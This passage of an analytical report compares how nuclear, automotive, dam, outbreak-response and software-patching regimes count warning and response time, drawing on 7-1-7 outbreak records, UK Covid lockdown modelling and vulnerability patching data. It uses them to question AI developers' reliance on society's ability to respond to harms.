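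| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider the change |

A proposal must meet both sets of limits. Suppose a change would add five core damage accidents per million years of operation (5 × 10⁻⁶ a year). If the containment would hold until people had left, the increase counts only as core damage and falls in the middle row. If the same accidents would release large amounts of material before an evacuation, the increase also counts as early release and falls in the bottom row, and the NRC would not normally consider the change.

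The limits for early releases are ten times stricter throughout. Core damage frequency is a proxy for the risk of dying of cancer years later, and large early release frequency is a proxy for the risk of dying soon after the accident. The rules for reactors that are shut down help explain the factor of ten. The containment is not in operation during some shutdown work, which makes the early release limit impractical. The operator may then use a stricter core damage limit, such as 10⁻⁵, to keep the overall risk equivalent. In effect, the rules allow core damage to be ten times as frequent when the containment is working. A plant that meets the core damage limit also meets the early release limit if no more than one in ten core damage accidents leads to a large early release.

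Only part of that factor is credit for time, because a containment also reduces how much material escapes. The NRC also has a time requirement for newer plants. In the more likely severe accidents, the containment should stay leaktight for about 24 hours after core damage begins.

The guide also limits how far an emergency response can replace prevention. Operators have to keep a reasonable balance among preventing accidents, containing radioactive material and protecting the public, and the NRC prefers engineered systems to measures that depend on procedures. A good evacuation plan therefore does little to justify a weak containment. The operator must justify the change it wants.

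### Cars

Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers consider the driver's ability to respond when they rate each hazard. They rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure (the probability of being in a situation where the fault is dangerous) from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics.

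Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level below A is QM ("quality management"), which requires only ordinary quality controls. Here is part of the grid for hazards that could kill, from Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*.

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |
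| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |

Suppose a fault in electronic power steering could cause a fatal crash (S3) in an everyday driving situation (E4). If the fault pulls the wheel gently enough that drivers can easily hold their lane, engineers might rate it C1, and the system needs level B. If the fault turns the wheel sharply before drivers can react, the rating is C3 and the system needs level D, even though the crash is equally bad and the driving situation equally common.

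In this grid, lowering controllability by one class has the same effect as raising exposure by one class. A potentially fatal hazard that is easy to control in a very common situation is rated B, and so is one that is hard to control in a situation two classes rarer. The standard excludes hazards rated C0, however severe they could be. This is somewhat like OpenAI's speed criterion, which excludes harms that are both gradual and remediable. But carmakers can test whether drivers are able to control a hazard by putting them in a simulator or on a test track.

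Controllability depends on time, but also on whether the driver notices the fault and can correct it. A fault that develops slowly therefore gets a lower rating only if the driver can use the extra time. Brakes that weaken over several months might still be hard to control if the driver discovers the problem only during an emergency stop.

Looking up the level is mechanical, but engineers can disagree about the ratings that determine it. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) therefore provides a method and example results that companies can compare with their own. It covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

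### Dams

Dam engineers have done the most to quantify the effect of warning time. According to FERC (2020), the US energy regulator, the expected loss of life falls once a flood takes longer to arrive than people need to receive a warning and evacuate. The best-known estimates of this effect are in *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure* (Graham, 1999), written for the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that manages dams. Graham used data from about 40 floods to estimate what fraction of the people in a flood's path would die. The fraction depends on the flood's severity, the warning time, and whether the people issuing the warning understand how bad the flood will be.

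A flood of medium severity destroys homes but leaves trees or wreckage that people can climb onto. For such a flood in a town of 5,000 people, multiplying Graham's recommended fatality rates by the population gives the following numbers of deaths.

| Warning before the water arrives | Fatality rate | Expected deaths | Deaths using Graham's suggested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 750 | 150–1,750 |
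| 15–60 minutes, severity poorly understood | 4% | 200 | 50–400 |
| 15–60 minutes, severity well understood | 2% | 100 | 25–200 |
| Over 60 minutes, severity poorly understood | 3% | 150 | 25–300 |
| Over 60 minutes, severity well understood | 1% | 50 | 10–100 |

More than an hour of clear warning saves 700 of the 750 people who would otherwise die. The quality of the warning matters too. In Graham's table, a vague warning more than an hour ahead leaves more people dead than a clear one less than an hour ahead. Before the Johnstown flood of 1889, which killed about 2,209 people, the town largely ignored a telegraph warning about the dam. When a coal-waste dam failed at Buffalo Creek in 1972, few people reacted to the warnings because there had been at least four false alarms.

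Two dam failures show how much difference a warning can make. At Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976, warnings began an hour and a quarter before the dam failed, and 11 of the 25,000 people at risk died. At Laurel Run in Pennsylvania a year later, nobody issued a warning, and 40 of the 150 people at risk died. Other conditions also differed, since Teton failed around noon in good weather and Laurel Run failed at night during a storm, above a narrow valley. Even so, Graham thinks a warning at Laurel Run would probably have brought deaths close to zero, and a failure of Teton at 3 a.m. would have killed hundreds.

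The table's percentages are based on limited evidence, and Graham adjusted them by judgement so that they would follow a consistent pattern. In the medium-severity floods studied, an average of 14% of people died when there was no warning and 3.5% died when there was more than an hour of clear warning. This is a fourfold difference, but the recommended rates differ fifteenfold. Each of the two categories for 15–60 minutes of warning was based on only one case. Graham also argued that earlier formulas based on similar data may overstate how many lives warnings save, because floods that leave time for a warning may be milder anyway.

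The Bureau of Reclamation has since replaced this table with graphs. *RCEM* (2015) draws on more than 60 floods and plots fatality rates against water depth multiplied by speed, with one graph for little or no warning and another for adequate warning. The engineers drew the suggested limits by eye. They set no fixed number of minutes for "adequate" because half an hour may be enough for a small town, while a large city may need many hours. They also divide warning time into detecting the threat, deciding to issue a warning, notifying those at risk and spreading the message. These stages resemble the detection, decision and deployment that make up response lag.

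Under the manual, analysts also avoid counting the benefit of evacuation twice by applying the fatality rate to everyone who was in the flood's path before any warning. The rate already accounts for people who leave, so subtracting evacuees first could make the estimate too low. Discounting an AI harm because it is slow can double count in the same way.

### From expected deaths to a stricter limit

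*RCEM* (2014) includes worked examples of the Bureau of Reclamation's new method. In one, a dam stands 6.5 miles above a town of about 5,000 people, and the water would reach the town in half an hour. The analysts assume roughly the same flood and the same population at risk for three kinds of failure, but different amounts of warning.

| Cause of failure | Warning | Best estimate of deaths | Range |
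|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme flood | Many hours, with staff watching the dam day and night | 8 | 1–24 |
| Erosion inside the dam | Probably enough by day, often too little at night | 350 | 30–1,600 |
| Earthquake | Often little or none, with possible damage to roads and phone networks | 770 | 180–2,380 |

The Bureau multiplies these deaths by the annual probability of failure and compares the result with a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year. If an extreme flood were the only danger, the example dam would meet the guideline as long as its chance of failure was below 1 in 8,000 a year. If an earthquake were the only danger, the chance would have to be below 1 in 770,000. The earthquake limit is almost 100 times stricter, mainly because people would have less time to escape.

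A dam that exceeds the risk guideline doesn't automatically have to be rebuilt. In another of the Bureau's examples, the estimated risk is slightly above the guideline, and the engineers recommend monitoring the seepage through the dam, doing a better flood study, and then reassessing the risk.

### Speed of onset in corporate risk scores

Companies use speed much more loosely. COSO, a US committee that publishes guidance on corporate risk management, suggested in 2012 that companies could assess risks by "vulnerability and speed of onset" as well as by impact and likelihood. Its paper recommends scoring each factor from 1 to 5, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Internal Auditor's *The Velocity of Risk* defines "velocity of risk", which is much the same idea as speed of onset, as "the speed or ferocity with which events occur".

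Such scores can help a board decide what to discuss first, but they are a weak basis for a safety limit. If a manager scores a cyber attack 5 for speed and a gradual loss of skilled staff 2, there may be no record of past cases to check either number against. A speed score also leaves out how long the company would take to respond, as does Google's reference to the "lower velocity" of manipulation.

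### How far the precedents apply to AI

The rules for reactors, cars and dams show that regulators can include response time in a threshold and that engineers can work with the result. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could estimate response times for AI. Dam engineers know which way the water will flow and can calculate roughly when it will arrive. Emergency planners can count the residents and the roads out of town, and hold drills. For a manipulation campaign, nobody has a comparable forecast of whom it will reach and when, and it may be unclear who should issue a warning or how people should respond to it.

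Even the nuclear estimates are open to dispute. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes how critics complained after the 2011 Fukushima accident that risk models gave much lower frequencies for major accidents than a simple count of past accidents did, and that the models had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. The NRC commissioner who began the project was concerned that the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what the models are for. But Siu and colleagues accept that there is little direct evidence about rare accidents, even though the nuclear industry has decades of operating experience.

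Accident records from some dams may not apply well to others. Engineering guidelines from FERC (2020) warn that dams less than 50 feet high dominate the historical record, and the Bureau acknowledges that the record poorly represents many of its own, larger dams. Lang, Hill and Graham ask how to apply the 1999 rates now that people also hear of floods through social media, and whether the rates suit very large populations. Records of past propaganda are probably a worse guide to what an AI model could do than records of small dams are to large ones.

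Some features of these rules don't depend on good data. The NRC's definition of "early" and its requirement that the operator justify any change that increases risk would still make sense for a harm whose timing nobody knew precisely. By the same principle, a developer that wanted lighter safeguards on the grounds that society could respond would have to name the people who would respond and show how long they would need.

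Estimates need to be more accurate when the risk is closer to the limit. For the dam above the town of 5,000, the Bureau's analysts had little confidence in their death estimates. They still concluded that the risk was low, because failure was so unlikely that even a threefold error in the deaths shouldn't matter. An AI developer could use an equally rough estimate of response time for a model far below a threshold, but not for one close to it.

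## Outbreak records: how long detection and response take

Public health agencies probably have better records of their response times than anyone else who deals with growing harms. Several countries now record the date of each stage of their outbreak responses, and epidemiologists have estimated how many people died because Britain locked down a week late against Covid-19. Outbreaks also grow exponentially at first, so these records can be used to roughly check the formula in which harm depends on the number of doublings during the response lag.

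### The 7-1-7 target

Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021. Under this target, a health system should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within one more day, and complete an early response within seven days after that. The World Health Organization (WHO) included the target in its programme of work in 2025.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) explains how officials date each stage of an outbreak. An outbreak emerges on the day the first known patient falls ill or, for a disease always present in the area, on the day cases rise a set amount above their usual level. Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system, and notification is the day the responsible authority hears of it. The early response has seven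 parts: an investigation, an analysis of who is at risk, laboratory confirmation, treatment and infection control in health facilities, countermeasures in the community, public information, and a body to coordinate the work.

Four of these seven actions only have to begin, so a country can meet the target while the outbreak is still growing. If it uses the full 15 days, its response lag is therefore longer than 15 days. Cases that double every four days, roughly the rate of Covid-19 in Britain in March 2020, grow about 13-fold in 15 days.

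The 7-1-7 target is easy to remember because it is the same for every disease, but it does not account for doubling time. *Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases* (Swaan, van den Broek and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 48 studies from before the pandemic and compared the delays they reported with limits for particular diseases. To control measles, the typical delay between a patient's first symptoms and notification of the local health department must be at most two to five days, depending on conditions. A country that notified its first measles case on day eight could meet the detection and notification parts of the 7-1-7 target and still be too late by this standard. None of the studies reported delays short enough to meet these limits. Even by the studies' own deadlines, only 11 of 39 found that at least 80% of notifications were on time.

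### Results from seven countries

Bochner and colleagues worked with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to reconstruct the dates of 41 events between 2018 and 2022. Three later studies applied the same 7-1-7 target to more recent events in Liberia (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*), Cambodia (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*) and Thailand (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*).

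| Place and period | Events | Median days to detect | Median days to notify | Median days to complete early response | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 27% |
| Liberia, January 2024–June 2025 | 134 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 43% |
| Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 | 58 | 6 | Under 1 | 1 | 48% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,435 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

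The medians look much better than the final column, partly because an event has to meet the target at every stage. A country can do fairly well at each stage and still miss the full target for about half of events. In Thailand, 85% of events met the target for detection, 73% for notification and 83% for response. If success at each stage were independent of the others, about 51% of events would meet all three targets, which is very close to the actual figure.

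Some delays were also far longer than the medians. Detection took up to 157 days in the five-country study, 149 days in Cambodia and 69 days in Liberia. Early response took up to 72, 101 and 129 days, respectively.

In the five-country study, results varied widely by type of disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets, and the median early response took three days. None of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met all three. Detection took a median of 16 days for these outbreaks, and the early response took 31 more. A likely explanation is that haemorrhagic fevers alarm people in a way that familiar childhood diseases don't. The speed of the diseases doesn't explain the difference, since measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, was in the group with slower responses.

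Thailand's records fit that explanation. Thai law requires health workers to report a list of dangerous diseases within three hours and investigate them within 12. For these diseases, 95% of events met the 7-1-7 target for notification and 99% met it for response, but only 71% met it for detection, which is below the figure for all events. Alarm and a strict legal duty can speed up everything that happens after someone recognises the disease, but they don't help anyone recognise it sooner.

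### Where the delays arise

Officials in the five-country study named 41 bottlenecks to detection, 25 of them in health facilities or communities. The most common was that health workers didn't know of the disease or didn't suspect it. In Thailand and Cambodia, a main bottleneck was that people sought care late, and Cambodian officials also mentioned low awareness among private health workers. In Liberia, the problems included poorly trained staff and too little contact with communities.

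Notification is usually quick, and when it is slow the causes tend to be administrative. Officials in Liberia blamed electronic reporting systems and poor network coverage for delays. In Thailand, charity staff working in a camp reported a diarrhoea outbreak through the wrong channel, and the authorities then changed the rules for sharing data.

Response depends more on money and supplies. In the five-country study, 80% of events had at least one response action within a day of notification, but fewer than half had all the response actions within a week. Officials most often blamed a lack of resources to start the response, followed by slow laboratory confirmation and shortages of protective equipment and other countermeasures. Bochner and colleagues mention a study in Nigeria in which a standing fund for outbreak investigations sped up responses.

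Swaan and colleagues found that electronic reporting was faster than post, fax or telephone in 10 of 13 comparisons, but it seldom made notification fast enough to meet the deadlines. Software can shorten the time between a test result and a report, but not the time a patient waits before seeing a doctor or the time the doctor waits before ordering a test.

### How selection and dating affect the figures

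The percentages in the table shouldn't be used to rank countries, because events were selected differently. In the five-country study, officials chose serious events that represented their country's risks and had usable data, while Thailand included every infectious disease event that met its national criteria and had the necessary dates. Liberia took part in both the five-country study and a later one, but its 43% isn't good evidence of improvement, because about three fifths of the later events were mpox.

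Choosing events by severity could make the system look slower than it is, because an outbreak that officials catch early may never become serious enough to qualify. The system could also look faster than it is, because events with good records may be the ones that officials handled well. Outbreaks that nobody detected don't appear in any of the studies.

The choice of start date can also make detection look faster than it was. For a new disease, the official start is when the first patient investigators can find fell ill, but other people may have been infected earlier. If that patient fell ill on day 10 of the outbreak and a clinic recorded the disease on day 15, the official detection time is five days, although the outbreak is more than two weeks old. For a disease that is always present, the official start is when cases rise above the usual level, so setting a high threshold postpones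 it. Cambodia has a separate rule for rabies, under which the outbreak emerges when a person with a dog bite goes to hospital. This leaves out any time between the bite and the visit.

Missing dates can also make the response stage look shorter than it was. When the five-country study had no date for one of the seven response actions, it used the latest date available for the others. If the missing action happened last, the recorded response time is too short.

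Most of these problems make delays look shorter than they were, so the medians are probably optimistic. Even so, these are the only figures so far in this comparison of harms that measure how long real responses to growing threats took, and they are more useful than a general claim that society can adapt.

### Britain in early 2020

The 7-1-7 definition of detection requires only that someone record the event, which can reveal little about how far a disease has spread. In Britain, the minutes of the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies (SAGE) for 11 February 2020 stated that the country had eight confirmed Covid-19 cases, all in people infected abroad. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, points out that this was bound to be true, because people generally had to have travelled recently to qualify for a test. Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial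 College London who attended the meetings, thought the statement risked complacency.

The authorities had detected Covid-19 but had little idea how far it had spread. On 11 March, the detailed case records available to modellers listed 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Ten days later, when nearly all hospitals were reporting, they had 2,156 Covid-19 patients. Even if cases had doubled every three days, 16 patients would have become only about 160. Ferguson concludes that the earlier records missed more than 90% of hospital cases and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than they showed.

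Better counting could not have removed all of the delay. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and another four to be admitted to hospital, so each day's admissions reflected infections from about nine days before. With a doubling time of four days, new infections grew nearly fivefold over those nine days.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than the government had thought and that hospitals were at risk of being overwhelmed. The government advised people to keep their distance and isolate if ill on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary.

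Scientific advice also contributed to the delay. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the Inquiry's finding that government scientists underestimated the speed of the virus and at first advised against restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, accuses the Inquiry of rewriting history and says experts advised the government to do almost nothing. On either account, the decision stage was slow partly because people disagreed about what a response should achieve.

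### What a week's delay cost

The best-known estimate of the delay's effect is that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. Hallett (2025), in *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, the Inquiry's full findings, relied on a model from Ferguson's group for this figure. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) built the model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. It simulates the spread of infection by age group in each of England's seven health service regions and treats care homes and hospitals separately. The modellers fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then changed the lockdown date in the model.

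| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

A further week's delay would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, nearly four times as many as an earlier start would have prevented. This asymmetry is expected under exponential growth.

The model treats all care homes in a region as one group, leaves out travel between regions, and doesn't separately represent infections caught in hospital. The estimate for an earlier lockdown also assumes that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when far fewer had died. It covers only the first wave, and Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came earlier.

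In February 2026, the head of Britain's statistics regulator objected to the claim in the Inquiry's executive summary that modelling had "established" the number of deaths, because this overstated the certainty (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the Inquiry had described it as the effect of moving the lockdown alone. Connah (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

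The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). Their complaint is fair as a criticism of the summary's wording, but it doesn't give a reason to think the delay was harmless. Even the low end of the model's range implies about 10,000 fewer deaths without the delay.

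### Comparison with simple exponential growth

Ferguson estimates that Covid-19 cases in Britain were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. At that rate, cases double 1.7 to 1.9 times in a week, so if the whole response had come a week earlier, the epidemic would have been between a quarter and a third of its actual size at every stage. That implies about 70% fewer deaths, while in the detailed model the reduction is a little under half.

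*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) obtained a similar result to the simple calculation. It fitted three growth rates to confirmed cases in England. Daily cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once the voluntary measures took effect, then shrank by about 4% a day once the lockdown did. The paper then modelled what would have happened if both changes had come a week earlier.

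| Method | Reduction in deaths | Deaths avoided | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.7–4.2 days, applied to Knock and colleagues' total | 69–73% | 33,000–35,500 | To 1 July |
| Arnold and colleagues | 74% | 34,000 | To 1 June |
| Knock and colleagues | 47% | 23,000 | To 1 July |

The gap may be because people had already changed their behaviour before the lockdown. Gavi's *Did Covid lockdowns work* notes that people in Britain were moving around less before it became law. An earlier lockdown would have had less effect if it replaced a week in which cases were growing by 6% a day than if it replaced a week of growth at 21% a day. On Arnold and colleagues' figures, moving the lockdown earlier but not the voluntary measures would have lowered the peak in new cases by about a third, rather than about three quarters.

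However, Humpherson's letter makes this a poor explanation for the gap in the table. The detailed model also moved the voluntary measures, so most of the change in behaviour should have moved with them. Only changes people made before any official advice could explain part of the difference. Ferguson offers another explanation, that the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a milder spring, but the published estimate of 23,000 stops at 1 July, before that wave began.

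Care homes may explain more of it. They accounted for an estimated 28% of Covid-19 deaths by 1 August. In the model, infections in care homes kept rising during the lockdown, and halving contact between residents and the general population made little difference to deaths there. If an earlier lockdown had prevented 70% of deaths elsewhere but none in care homes, total deaths would have fallen by about 50%, close to the model's result. This is a rough check based on an extreme case, since an earlier lockdown would surely have kept the virus out of some homes. But it illustrates how the simple formula can overstate the value of speed when part of the harm has moved somewhere the response doesn't reach.

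*Estimating time-dependent contact* models lockdowns in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. In the model, starting them 7 or 14 days earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions in most cases. The exception was the second lockdown, where the effect of starting seven days earlier was uncertain. People had already been reducing their contacts before it began. An early official response helps less when the public has already started to respond on its own, and this is one way adaptation can make up for a slow government.

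An early response can also be shorter or less strict. Arnold and colleagues estimate that if both sets of measures had come a week earlier, England could have reached the same low level of new cases after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. Ferguson adds that a government that acts early can use somewhat weaker measures without causing more deaths, as long as they are strong enough to make the epidemic shrink. Acting early may not have these benefits for a harm with no equivalent of a lockdown, where nobody knows which measure would reverse its growth.

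### Vaccines and the 100 Days Mission

Vaccines took much longer than any of these measures. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to approve a vaccine in December, about 11 months later. That was extremely fast for a vaccine. Britain then took until July 2021 to offer every adult a first dose, about 18 months after the sequence was published, and many poorer countries waited considerably longer.

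The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Vaccines would then be ready more than seven months faster than they were for Covid-19. But at the rate Covid-19 spread in March 2020, cases would double 25 times in 100 days, turning a single case into more than 30 million. An unchecked epidemic would be largely over before the first doses were ready.

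A vaccine on this schedule would therefore help only if other measures had already slowed the epidemic. Limiting growth to tenfold over the 100 days would require a doubling time of about 30 days. The 100 days also don't include the time needed to vaccinate most of a population. In early 2021, Britain's governments used restrictions to gain that time. When the Delta variant appeared, they postponed the planned easing so that more people could be vaccinated first, and the Inquiry credits them with learning from the earlier lockdowns.

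### Which lags shrank after Covid-19

Britain's ability to measure the epidemic improved most. Ferguson describes its surveillance as far from adequate before 16 March 2020 but later as among the most comprehensive in the world. By the summer of 2020, two large surveys were testing samples of the general population, so estimates no longer depended on who sought a test.

Decision-making did not improve at the same rate as detection, and governments used up much of the extra warning time before acting. In autumn 2020, the British government had much better data and the experience of the spring, but the Inquiry found that it still acted too late. A short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened England's November lockdown or even made it unnecessary. Ministers in Wales received advice on 5 October to impose further restrictions but did not begin their two-week "firebreak"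 until 23 October. According to BBC News, the Inquiry called the repetition of the spring's mistakes "inexcusable".

Elsewhere, the 7-1-7 studies don't show whether responses have become faster, because none compares the same kinds of events in the same country before and after the pandemic. The median time to notification was already zero days in the five-country study. The median time to detection was six days in that study and also in the later records from Liberia and Cambodia. Early responses were quick in Cambodia and Thailand, but there is no earlier figure for either country to compare them with. The clearest change is that more governments now measure these delays. About 20 countries belong to the 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, and Thailand went from a trial in one region to national use within about a year.

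### Implications for AI-assisted biological threats

These records give developers little reason to rely on outbreak response instead of pre-release safeguards. Withdrawing a model doesn't stop a disease that is already spreading, and control then depends on the same clinics, laboratories and ministries that met the full 7-1-7 target in at most half of cases.

These records may also understate the delays a new disease would cause. Nearly all the events in the five-country study involved known diseases, and officials listed a new or unexpected pathogen as a bottleneck only three times out of 129. But the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't think of the disease in front of them. An unfamiliar illness would probably make that problem worse, and a laboratory without a suitable test could take longer to confirm it.

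A typical response time is also the wrong figure to use for a rare, severe risk. Imagine ten outbreaks that each begin with one case and double every six days. Officials detect nine of them after six days, when each has two cases, and the tenth after 60 days, when it has 1,024. The median detection time is six days, but the tenth outbreak accounts for 98% of the cases at detection. An estimate of the harm an AI model could cause should therefore include delays like the 157 days in the five-country study, not only the median of six.

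Faster detection would still be valuable, whether the next outbreak is natural or deliberate. If infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak eight days sooner means a quarter as many infections when the response starts. But that benefit depends on governments acting on the warning, and in autumn 2020 Wales took 18 days to do so.

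## Software flaws: time to exploit against time to patch

The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months, but a software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the patch to every customer at almost no cost. Customers then take weeks or months to install it, and some never do. The deployment stage of a response can therefore last for months even when the remedy already exists.

### From discovery to installation

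A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner didn't intend, such as read private files or take control of a machine. Using a flaw this way is called exploiting it. Normally, a security researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company writes and tests a patch, which is corrected code, and the public usually learns of the flaw when the patch comes out. Each organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch.

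An attacker who finds a flaw first keeps it secret. Security staff call a flaw a zero-day if attackers are using it before a patch exists. The danger continues after a patch is released, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the company repaired. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups attacked a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before there was a patch in 2025, and three more attacked it after the patches came out in late July.

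The company writes the patch once, but it has to be installed separately on every affected machine. Somebody has to know that the machine exists, check that the patch won't break anything, and perhaps take the machine out of service for an hour. Some machines never get the patch, such as a forgotten server, a hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business, or a home router whose owner doesn't know that routers need updates. These machines can stay open to attack for years.

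### Two measured clocks

Google, which owns the security company Mandiant, calculates the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative average means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch.

A negative average means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was available, but most of the flaws may still have been patched before they were attacked. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws 40 days before the patch and six flaws 15 days after it, the average is −7 days, even though six of the ten flaws had a patch first. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes exploitation before a patch as routine, which is a fair reading of the figure. It adds that espionage groups favour routers and similar network devices, which usually lack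 software to detect intruders.

The best-known figures on patching come from the yearly data breach report by Verizon, an American telecoms company. The figures cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws with confirmed attacks kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the results for about 13,000 organisations.

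| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first known attack | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days (2025 report) | 43 days (2026 report) |
| Share of catalogue flaws fully patched | 38% (2025 report) | 26% (2026 report) |

Attackers are exploiting software flaws faster, while defenders are taking longer to patch them. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed now begin with a software flaw, compared with 13% for stolen passwords, which used to be the most common way in.

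AI probably isn't the reason for the slower patching, because Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. A likelier cause is the growing number of flaws to fix. Verizon says that organisations often face more flaws than they have time to fix, according to Insurance Journal. Tenable, a security company that contributed data, saw a significant increase in the number of catalogue flaws that organisations had to deal with. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Defenders may be working as hard as before, because if an organisation fixes the same number of flaws each year while its list grows by 46%, the share it fixes falls from 38% to 26%.

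### Why known exploited flaws are an unusual sample

Both measures leave out flaws with no known attacks. Attackers ignore most flaws, so an average over exploited ones makes the typical flaw look more urgent than it is. Attackers may also appear faster in recent years than they were. If analysts group flaws by the year of disclosure, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 can't yet count towards the 2025 average, and adding it later will raise that average. The measures can also make attackers look slower than they were, because they count only up to the first attack that somebody noticed, and a careful spy may have been using the flaw for months by then.

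The patching figures probably also err in both directions. Flaws in the catalogue get more publicity than others, so organisations may patch them sooner. The data also come only from organisations that run scanning tools, and those without such tools are probably slower. But a flaw that everyone patches within a week may never be worth attacking and so may never enter the catalogue, which would leave the catalogue with too many flaws that organisations patch slowly.

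These biases affect the trend less than the level, because they would have to change a good deal from one year to the next to explain a drop from 38% to 26% on their own. Calculating the gap between time to exploit and time to patch is much riskier, since one is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different sets of flaws.

### The share still exposed when attacks begin

The data behind Verizon's figures form a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws that remain open over time. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for the curve over four yearly reports (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The two headline figures are enough to draw a rough version of it.

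They first need reconciling. If organisations fully patched only 26% of flaws, half of all flaws can't have been closed within 43 days. The median must therefore use a different count, perhaps one that includes only completed repairs. "Fully" is also a strict standard, since an organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 machines hasn't fully patched the flaw. The true share of exposed machines should lie somewhere between two simple curves, both of which start the clock when the patch comes out. In the hopeful one, every machine eventually gets the patch and half have it by day 43:

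share exposed after t days = 2^(−t/43)

In the gloomy one, only 26% of machines ever get the patch, and half of those have it by day 43:

share exposed after t days = 1 − 0.26 × (1 − 2^(−t/43))

| First attack | Exposed, hopeful curve | Exposed, gloomy curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the patch (2025 average) | 100% | 100% |
| 3 days after | 95% | 99% |
| 30 days after | 62% | 90% |
| 63 days after (2018 average) | 36% | 83% |

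Patching at today's speed would protect between a sixth and two thirds of machines before the first attack if attackers were as slow as they were in 2018. Against attackers as fast as those in 2025, it protects none in the average case.

Faster patching would still help. On the hopeful curve, a typical machine is open to attack for 50 days, 7 before the patch is released and 43 after. Halving the time to patch would cut the total to about 28 days. Installing patches faster would not remove the first 7 days, which depend on who finds the flaw first.

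Averages across machines also make an organisation look better defended than it is. An attacker needs only one way in, and a company that has patched 99% of its 500 machines still has five unpatched.

### Deadlines for patching

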